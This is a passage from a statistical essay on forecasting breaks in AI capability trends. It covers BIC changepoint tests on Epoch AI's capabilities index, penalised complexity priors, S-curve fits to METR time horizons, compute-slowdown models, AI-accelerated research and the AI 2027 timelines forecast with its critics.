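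Epoch AI did this calculation for the ECI. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had set a record, and tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The BIC was 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one, which gives a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the bend. With 17 data points, the penalty for adding the bend is a factor of 17, so the bend must have made the data about 97 times as probable.

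The probability of a bend depends on how likely it seemed beforehand as well as on the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 5.7 raises a 50% probability to 85%, but a 10% probability to only 39%. Comparing BICs directly amounts to starting at even odds. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (2015) points out that methods based on the BIC can't easily incorporate an analyst's prior beliefs.

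Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the frontier data, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. The 90% interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new slope could have been from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. So the data favour a bend, but its size is much less certain. Epoch AI didn't compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which might have fitted just as well without any sudden change.

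The fraction 1/N is a poor break weight for the future because the number of data points has little to do with how often trends break. If developers had released twice as many record-setting models over the same four years, the penalty would have been 1 to 34 instead of 1 to 17. The larger penalty does little harm in a test for a past break, since more data also make a real bend easier to detect. In a forecast, nothing offsets it, because there are no data yet on the next break.

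### Why the standard criterion finds too many breaks

The BIC's penalty of ln N per parameter comes from an approximation that assumes the fit gets worse smoothly as a parameter moves away from its best value. But when the date of a break moves past a data point, that point switches from one segment to the other, and the measure of fit has a corner or a jump. Siegmund concludes in *Model Selection in Change-Point Like Problems via a Modified Bayes Information Criterion* that the BIC's assumptions don't apply to such problems.

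Zhang and Siegmund (2007), in *A Modified Bayes Information Criterion*, derived a replacement for the standard criterion for data that follow Brownian motion with changing drift, the continuous version of Farmer and Lafond's random walk. The modified criterion measures fit in the same way but penalizes parameters differently.

The *Selective Review* reports that the ordinary BIC finds too many breaks in simulations. This makes sense, because searching through many dates gives the bent line many chances to fit a chance run of high or low results, and the BIC penalizes the whole search as if it were one ordinary parameter. *Consistent model selection in segmented line regression* (Kim and Kim, 2015) proposes a harsher penalty to counter the same tendency for lines that bend without jumping, the shape Epoch AI fitted to the ECI.

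The size of the penalty matters a lot with so few data points. If each break counted as three parameters instead of two, the odds would start at 1 to 89 with 20 data points. With Epoch AI's 17 points, they would start at 1 to 70, and the Bayes factor would fall from 5.7 to about 1.4, which is hardly any evidence.

Both of Epoch AI's fits also assume that each model's distance from the line is independent of the previous model's. If shocks persist, as they do in a random walk, a few lucky releases in a row can look like a change in slope, and the BIC's penalty doesn't account for this.

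### Letting the forecaster set the penalty

Penalised complexity priors let the user choose the penalty. *Penalising model component complexity* (Simpson, Rue and colleagues, 2014) starts from a "base model", the simplest version of whatever the analyst is fitting. For a capability trend, this could be a straight line. Other versions get less probability the further they are from the base model.

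They measure how far using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KLD), the information that someone loses by using the base model when the more flexible model is true. The distance is

d = √(2 × KLD).

If the errors are normal and of a fixed size, the divergence grows with the square of the change in slope, so taking the square root makes the distance proportional to the change itself. Every further step of the same length then multiplies the prior by the same factor, which produces an exponential distribution. The user sets how fast it falls by naming a large value U and the probability α of exceeding it:

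P(change > U) = α, so the rate is λ = −ln(α)/U.

As a simplified example, suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that the ECI's slope will change by more than 10 points a year, in either direction. Then λ is 0.30, and the chance of a change larger than *x* is

P(change > x) = e^(−λx) = 0.05^(x/10).

This gives a 12% probability that the slope changes by more than 7 points a year. If the present slope is 14 points a year, 12% is the break weight for someone who defines a break as a slope that rises or falls by at least half. The forecaster still has to divide the 12% between accelerations and slowdowns. The slope can't drop by more than 14 points a year, because a line of records never falls, so the distribution has to stop there on that side. Simpson and colleagues allow for such limits.

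This prior puts no probability on the slope staying exactly the same. Half of its probability is on changes smaller than 2.3 points a year, which are too small to call a break. A "spike-and-slab" prior instead puts a lump of probability on no change and spreads the rest over other values. The earlier mixture forecast, with 70% on the trend holding, is closer to this. Simpson and colleagues avoid spike-and-slab priors mainly because they are hard to compute in models with many parts, but that isn't a problem when comparing three slopes.

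The shape of the distribution matters as much as the stated probability. Each of these priors gives a 5% chance of a change above 10 points a year:

| Shape of the prior | Above 7 | Above 10 | Above 14 | Above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (half of the bell curve) | 17% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.009% |
| Exponential | 12% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Half-Cauchy | 7% | 5% | 3.6% | 2.5% |

The half-Cauchy prior makes a change of more than 20 points almost 300 times as probable as the normal prior does. Simpson and colleagues found little difference between exponential and half-Cauchy tails in their experiments, while normal tails performed badly when the truth was moderately flexible. But those experiments had data that could correct the prior. For a break that hasn't happened yet, the forecaster has only the prior, so choosing between 0.25% and 2.5% directly changes the forecast.

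The method also works for gradual bends. *Penalized complexity priors for degrees of freedom in Bayesian P-splines* (2015) applies it to splines, which are smooth curves that can bend anywhere. The user can set the penalty through the curve's degrees of freedom, a measure of its flexibility, without choosing a date for a break.

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, object that "base model" and "model component" have no precise mathematical definition, and they doubt that the principles can go far beyond specific models. The lack of a definition matters for AI trends because time horizons grow roughly exponentially, so a forecaster who took linear growth in hours as the base model would penalise the trend that others treat as normal. Simpson and colleagues claim only that their priors are "useful, understandable, conservative, and better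 than doing nothing at all". The 5% in the ECI example is still a judgement, though a forecaster can take it from the base rates or age formulas.

### From past breaks to future ones

A forecaster can be 85% sure that the ECI bent in 2024 and still not know how likely it is to bend in 2027. A model of past breaks can even rule out another one. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) builds on a model in which a series passes through numbered regimes, each with its own parameters. If the record contains six breaks, the model has seven regimes, and the seventh never ends. The model can describe the record, but its forecasts give another break zero probability.

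Pesaran and colleagues instead give the current regime a probability *p* of surviving each period. They estimate *p* from the regime's length so far, *n*, and two numbers, *a* and *b*, that describe how long regimes usually last:

p ~ Beta(a + n, b + 1).

The average hazard rate is then (b + 1)/(a + b + n + 1). If *a* and *b* are both 1, so that every value of *p* is equally likely at the start, the ECI trend's hazard after the 32 months since April 2024 is 2/35, or 5.7% a month. This is about twice what Laplace's rule gives, because the formula adds one break to the regime's record. The chance of a break within a year is 46%.

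That number is high because the starting assumption is vague. With more breaks in the record, the method can estimate *a* and *b* from the data. Pesaran and colleagues found six breaks in monthly interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills from 1947 to 1997. From these, they estimated that a new regime had about a 2.8% chance of ending each month, or 29% in its first year.

The model also uses past regimes to estimate how large the next break might be. It assumes that the parameters after each break come from a common distribution, and it estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the regimes so far. The forecast is a weighted average over every possible break date, including several breaks or none. This solves the timing problem with using an age formula in a mixture, because a break in the eleventh month of a one-year forecast affects only one month of growth.

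For the ECI, this part of the method would rely on only two slopes, roughly 8 and 15 points a year. Their average is about 12, so the model would predict that the next break will slow progress. That would be a strange prediction when the only break on record was an acceleration, and two slopes are far too few to support it.

Pesaran and colleagues tested the method by forecasting interest rates for the 60 months after December 1997. Its typical error (root mean square) was 1.36 percentage points, compared with about 2.0 for three standard methods, including one that used only the latest five years. Rates fell sharply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the most extreme tenth of the no-break forecast about two-thirds of the time, but never in the most extreme tenth of the forecast that allowed for breaks.

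This is good evidence that allowing for future breaks can help, but all 60 forecasts started from the same month and covered what was probably a single break. In a calmer five years, the wider forecast would have been less likely to do better. Pesaran and colleagues expect a forecast that assumes no new breaks to do well when the current regime has lasted long enough to estimate precisely and another break is very unlikely.

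### Testing curves on later data

Another approach is to judge each curve by how well it predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. This doesn't need a formula for penalizing bends, because a curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict that data badly.

Epoch AI used this test in its April 2026 study of whether AI progress had accelerated. The study covered four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. For each metric, it compared eight curves. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once if the bend improved the BIC. A third had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Four curves accelerated smoothly, and the last was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

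The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of models that came out later. It then added one data point at a time, refitting the curve and measuring the error again, until it reached the end of the data. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance.

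Three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of separate lines performed best. In that fit, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI's broad conclusions stayed the same across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main releases from three large developers.

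But several curves were nearly tied. To see which ones, Epoch AI compared the curves again after removing one observation at a time (or a tenth of the record at a time, for daily data). Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI calls the technique approximate. For any one metric, several accelerating curves did well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

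A near tie over six months can hide enormous differences later on. In this invented example, three curves all start at 160 ECI points with a slope of 14 points a year:

| Curve | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 167 | 174 | 188 | 216 |
| Quadratic, slope rising by 4 points each year | 168 | 176 | 196 | 248 |
| Hyperbola that reaches infinity after 5 years | 168 | 178 | 207 | 440 |

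After six months, the curves differ by less than a point, while the forecast error in the earlier ECI example had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points. The six-month test can therefore support the claim that progress sped up, but it gives little guidance on progress over four years.

The three accelerating metrics also overlap, because they all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have focused their reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. And although each fit in the test excluded later scores, Epoch AI chose the list of curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already well known. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had little reason to include separate lines for reasoning models, because nobody had released one yet.

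Epoch AI's list of eight models was better suited to finding accelerations than slowdowns. Its smooth curves could only speed up, and it included no S-curve. A slowdown could appear only as a less steep second line in one of the two-line models.

### The plateau that didn't arrive

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) used S-curves and reached the opposite conclusion, that progress is slowing. Besides its two-part model of base and reasoning abilities, it fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models. This curve put the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

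The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. These errors are in-sample, meaning that the researchers measured them on the same AI models they had used to fit the curves. They acknowledged this limitation, and that their two-part model had more parameters than METR's. They also said the comparison was unfair because they had fitted the S-curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR had minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm.

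That last difference probably matters most. In squared minutes, a 10% error on a horizon of 162 minutes counts for 262, while a factor-of-two error on GPT-4's 5 minutes counts for about 29. The score therefore depends mostly on the last few models, which the S-curve could follow closely. The BIC wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it penalises extra parameters but assumes the analyst has described the errors correctly. With 15 models and one extra parameter for the S-curve, putting these errors into the formula would favour the S-curve by about 40 million to 1.

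An S-curve that starts near zero is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's figures, as tabulated by Epoch AI, show a record of 91 minutes in April 2025 and 110 minutes in July, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours. On 22 January, METR (2026) had already reported a horizon above that ceiling, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper's fit stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 measurement alone wasn't decisive against the ceiling, because its 95% confidence interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

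The next record was much harder to reconcile with the curve, because even the low end (5.3 hours) of the confidence interval that Planned Obsolescence gave for Claude Opus 4.6 was above the ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a "hall of fame" of curves that flattened too early. A list like that leaves out trends that did flatten, such as the COVID-19 and housing series that misled Merrill and colleagues' language models.

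The paper's two-part model lasted longer. It put the inflection point for reasoning on 6 June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July. On 9 June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR judged Mythos 5 roughly on trend but couldn't use those tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. Both forecasts predicted continued growth up to then, so we can't use this result to choose between them.

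The curves should have diverged by November 2026. In the two-part model, reasoning is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, so the horizon could do little more than double afterwards. If the horizon grew from 5 hours in November 2025 at METR's slow trend since 2019, it would be about 10 hours at the inflection point in early July 2026, which puts the ceiling at roughly 20 hours. According to Faisal, the best models could finish tasks of about 40 hours, a working week, by November 2026. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues also found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

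The paper's broader argument holds despite the failed forecast. The paper proves that if overall capability is the product of several S-curves with staggered inflection points, it grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last one. In this simple version, growth slows each time a component passes its inflection point. A new component, such as reasoning, can speed it up again, but a curve fitted to the total can't show whether another will arrive. The researchers said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than produce a rigorous forecast of their own, and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

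### When two curves fit equally well

With AI trends, forecasters have to wait for developers to release new models before they can see which curve was right. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, could create the later data themselves by training their models for longer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning in two separate runs, one on mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus some coding. They then fitted two scaling laws to the benchmark scores, with *C* as the compute used so far:

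log-linear: R(C) = R₀ + k ln(C/C₀)

log-sigmoid: R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C₁/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, and the other constants come from the fit. In the log-linear law, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, while in the log-sigmoid law the score levels off at a ceiling, *A*.

Both laws fitted very well up to training step 200, and their curves were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, and the predictions diverged. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run with coding problems began to level off, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its average score, which the log-sigmoid law predicted better.

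The small differences in fit before step 200 did not help in choosing between the log-linear and log-sigmoid laws. For the run with coding problems, the log-linear law fit a planning benchmark called ACPBench slightly better, with an R² of 0.934 against 0.926, but the log-sigmoid law then predicted that benchmark better. When the researchers measured compute in training steps instead of GPU-hours, the log-sigmoid law fit better from the start.

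Estimates of the ceiling were just as fragile. For the same run's scores on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the log-sigmoid law gave a ceiling of 48.5% when fitted against GPU-hours and 38.0% when fitted against training steps. A forecast that progress would stop at either number would have depended mostly on the choice of horizontal axis.

Cheng and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the close match. Under their assumptions, each law approximates the same training process over a limited range, with an error that shrinks with the square of the range's width. Halving the range can therefore reduce the difference between the laws to about a quarter. Collecting data over a wider range helps distinguish them much more than adding measurements within the same range.

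The experiment involved one base model and two runs, so it can't show how often AI trends level off. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, while the ECI and the time horizon have no built-in limit. But the experiment does show what to do when two curves make the existing data about equally probable. The Bayes factor between them is close to 1, so the forecaster should keep the weights they had before the fit. Someone who gave the log-linear law 70% at the start of training should still have given it about 70% at step 200, however well it fitted.

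## Adjusting for known causes and settling on a number

In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested the R-7 Semyorka, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. It cut the shortest time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. This was one of the ten large, robust jumps in the AI Impacts data. Nobody could have predicted it from the record of aircraft speeds, but Grace argues that someone who also watched rockets could "plausibly" have done so.

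A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its path, like a thrown ball, so the distance it covers determines its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees that lands a distance *R* away has an average ground speed of √(gR/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest route across the Atlantic, that is about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the aircraft trend. Even if the speed and range of rockets both grew smoothly, the transatlantic record would still jump when a rocket could first reach the other side. There would have been no jump if rockets had improved only as fast as planes.

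The jump in speed with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic had a similar cause. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Planes didn't get that range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

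The missile forecaster would have had a second trend to watch, a law of physics connecting it to the record, and a known distance to cross. Arguments about AI rarely have all three. The more of them an argument has, the more it should shift the break weight, provided the change it predicts would come before the forecast date. The current slope already includes the effect of causes now at work. Growing compute has helped produce the ECI's 14 points a year, so steady growth in compute is a reason to expect the trend to continue, and only a change in that growth is a reason to expect a break.

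### Slower growth of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's trend. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor *A*, which grows as developers find better algorithms. Developers find them by running experiments, which take compute of their own, *E*:

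dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

A positive *β* means that each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more experiments than the last. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate, so compute ends up driving both factors. Time horizons and compute had both grown exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

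where *c* is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. But they don't consider the evidence decisive, because the horizons levelled off a little at the top and the test covered only two families.

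They then applied the equation to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. On those projections, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

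This is a strong argument for a slower slope in a five-year forecast, but it adds little to the chance of a break in the next 12 months. Even after that, the slope might not fall by half. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030. If the ECI's slope is proportional to the growth rate of compute, that slowdown would lower the slope from 14 points a year to about 10.

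The equation also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues state that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Their forecast therefore can't be used to estimate how likely that acceleration is.

### One-off gains from reinforcement learning

METR forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning had limited room to scale up. If a developer uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in that amount raises the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the compute, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. On this reasoning, the trend would be steep at first and then return to roughly its old slope.

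Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and he thought they might also get much larger training runs to work well. This could have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August.

His review that month, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), found no such jump. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record, so progress was about 50% faster than the historical rate. Greenblatt added that the data also fitted a one-time bump when OpenAI released its o3 model, with growth closer to the old rate since then.

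He lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He wrote that most of the remaining ways of reaching full automation before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough that broke the trend. He expected doublings about every 170 days for the next two years.

The review also contains a rare example of two named forecasters disagreeing about the probability of a specific break. The break was a speedup, before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, in which doublings came on average twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170-day trend because longer tasks had become easier to master. Greenblatt gave this a probability of 10% to 15%. By his account, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave it about 35%.

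Greenblatt's trend reached a two-week horizon around the start of 2028, which implies a horizon of about 15 hours in mid-November 2026. In its results that month, METR put the best models at about a working week, although on a changed set of tasks. By then, Redwood Research had published its view that time horizons were well into superexponential growth, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last.

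The argument for a jump failed in 2025, and the speed-up came after Greenblatt had lowered his estimates. The argument that gains from reinforcement learning would soon run out hasn't done better so far, since the doubling time in November was only about 3.6 months. The boost from reinforcement learning could still be fading, if another cause has more than offset it.

### AI speeding up AI research

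The most direct evidence on this cause comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

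METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

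When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The lower factor is more relevant to an ECI forecast, because the frontier includes every company's models. It would raise a slope of 14 points a year to about 20, a clear acceleration but well short of a doubling. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

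Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual way of estimating this:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

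Once AI does all the research, better algorithms also lead to more research. If *r* is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. If *r* is below 1, progress gradually dwindles.

The estimate of *r* may be too high because some algorithms help only in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ operations, the new methods might just match the old ones using 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would make them 2.5 times as efficient. Measured as growth rates, this difference would lower *r* by about a quarter, enough to take an estimate of 1.2 below 1. Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because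 companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time, and he asks them to publish the data that would show how large it is.

METR's simpler model, from February, shows how hard it is for automation to double the pace of software progress. If AI does a fraction *f* of research tasks almost instantly, people can spend all their time on the rest, so their labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far, or twice as far if half the tasks are automated. But research also needs compute for experiments, and with METR's values, doubling the labour speeds up software progress by only 7% to 27%. Automation would have to cover at least 86% of tasks to double the speed by itself, and the model's estimate of the actual share in January 2026 was 25% to 50%. If METR is right that AI caused most of a twofold acceleration by October, then either automation spread very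 fast or labour matters more than the model assumed.

Of the causes considered here, this one is the strongest reason to change a 12-month forecast, because it is already happening, METR has measured it, and there is a mechanism by which it could grow. The weakest part of the argument is the link between one company's internal progress and the best score among released models.

### The growth curves in AI 2027

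Forecasters have tried to build such causes into explicit models. The best-known attempt, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI taking over AI research. It estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in March 2025, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months.

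They gave separate weights to three growth curves. Each doubling takes as long as the last on the exponential curve, 10% less time on the superexponential curve, and 10% more on the subexponential curve. The table compares the curves at the median doubling time, leaving out the other adjustments.

| Curve | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Growth in first year | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a ten-year horizon |
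|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 40% | 7.7-fold | 28 months | 37 months |
| Exponential | 45% | 50% | 6.3-fold | 42 months | 73 months |
| Subexponential | 10% | 10% | 5.6-fold | 65 months | 168 months |

Taken as break weights, these are 55% and 50%, so neither forecaster penalised departures from the exponential. Yet the curves hardly differ in the first year. The doubling time added much more uncertainty over that year, because the ends of its 80% range, 2.5 and 9 months, give 28-fold and 2.5-fold growth. The choice of curve matters most at long horizons. Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder was a ten-year horizon, and Jurkovic's was one and a half months.

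Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for putting a high weight on superexponential growth. METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 to 2025, half the long-run figure, though from few data points. They also thought that, at least for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

A blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which gives the forecasters' views as of December 2025, sets out the main objections and answers them. One was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, however low it starts. If the first doubling takes a time *T* and each one after it takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take

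T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T.

With *T* at 4.5 months, this is 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that began at 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that began at 15 minutes.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. They think the horizon doubles more slowly when AI is less capable, so starting with a much weaker AI would move the whole curve later. This is a reasonable answer, but the forecast depends heavily on *T*, since doubling times of 2.5 and 9 months put the infinite horizon in April 2027 and September 2032, respectively.

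Titotal also found that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards. The forecasters traced much of this to a mistake in their code. They had meant AI's contribution to research speed to grow slowly at first, reaching a factor of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this made Lifland's median date nine months later. With other corrections, many from titotal and another critic, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

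They now thought the weight on superexponential growth should have been above 45%, though they admitted that their original reasoning was underdeveloped. They argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which growth can reach in a finite time only if it is faster than exponential. They also argued that planning and correcting mistakes take much the same skills in a one-year project as in a two-year one, so an AI that masters one should soon master the other. They didn't consider the recent speed-up in METR's data strong evidence either way.

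The argument from infinite horizons is sound if AI eventually surpasses people at everything, but it barely constrains when the curve starts to bend. Lifland's intuition was that substantial bending would begin at horizons of weeks to months, and that the model's curve bends too early. The argument also depends on measuring tasks in human time. Lifland expected the ECI to keep rising in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), although AI research automation might steepen the line over time. A forecaster therefore can't use the 45% from a time-horizon model as the weight for a faster ECI slope.

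### The AI Futures Model

The group's next model, the AI Futures Model, represents AI progress as a feedback loop. Researchers and computing power produce better software, which raises effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can automate more of the coding, which speeds up the research. In a second phase, AI also surpasses people in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments.

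The model replaces the separate weights for three curves with a number for how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. A value of 1 gives exponential growth and a lower value gives superexponential growth. Lifland's median was 0.92. In a note on its simpler model, METR calls this setting extremely influential because it could move the arrival of an AI that automates all coding from 2028 to 2049. Although the model has 33 parameters, much of the earlier disagreement about the curve weights had become disagreement about this parameter.

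Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accepted that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including this one. They added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation requires. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines them.

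A simplified version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in May 2028.

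The present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found at most 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. This choice moves the forecast by 20 months, while the setting for time horizons moves it by 21 years.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about how automation speeds up research. Evidence soon cast doubt on those assumptions. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had found in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of the model had assigned less than a 4% probability to a speed-up as large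 as the one they inferred from METR's report.

### Extrapolating without a causal account

These cases give some support to forecasters who prefer to extend the trend line without adjusting for causes. In August 2025, the causal argument for a jump was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. People can also find a plausible cause for almost any break, in either direction, and each cause added to a model is another chance to make a mistake. The nine-month error in the AI 2027 model was in how it handled AI speeding up research, which a straight-line extrapolation doesn't include.

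But a line fitted to the past can't include an effect that is just beginning. METR's note says that its simpler model probably can't be tested on earlier data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. Extending the ECI trend has the same problem. It assumes either that the effect will stay small or that something else will cancel it out, and the historical fit is no evidence for that.

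Titotal argued more broadly that people shouldn't base life decisions on models without strong conceptual justification or empirical validation. The forecasters answered that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school is betting on how soon AI will change the profession, even if they refuse to put a number on it. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the detail of titotal's investigation but finds titotal much more confident about these philosophical conclusions than about the technical ones.

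Both sides have a point, so a forecaster can use a causal argument but limit how much it changes the forecast. If the probability of a break is 8% before hearing the argument, and arguments this good are three times as common before a break as when the trend holds, the odds of a break rise from 0.087 to 0.26 and the probability to 21%. That is a big increase, but the trend is still more likely to hold. Reaching 50% would take arguments more than 11 times as common before a break, and the record of causal arguments about AI so far doesn't justify a ratio that high.

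### Getting to one number

The forecaster first defines the break. In this example, it is a lasting change in the ECI frontier's slope, from 14 points a year to at least 28 or at most 7, beginning within the next 12 months. The change must be lasting because one year's gain can mislead. With the earlier standard deviation of 4.7 points, the frontier has a 7% chance of gaining 7 points or less in a year even if the trend is unbroken.

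The methods covered so far give very different answers for those 12 months.

| Method | Chance | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' count, by year | 0.1% | Upward jumps worth a century of progress |
| Grace's quick count, assuming 200-year histories | 0.25% | Sharp changes in slope |
| Sempere's estimate, raised for AI | 0.6% | Big upward jumps |
| Davidson's formula, 10% first-year chance | 8% | Any break, counting from April 2024 |
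| AI Impacts' count, with six records a year | 8% | Upward jumps worth a century of progress |
| Gott's formula | 27% | Any break, counting from April 2024 |
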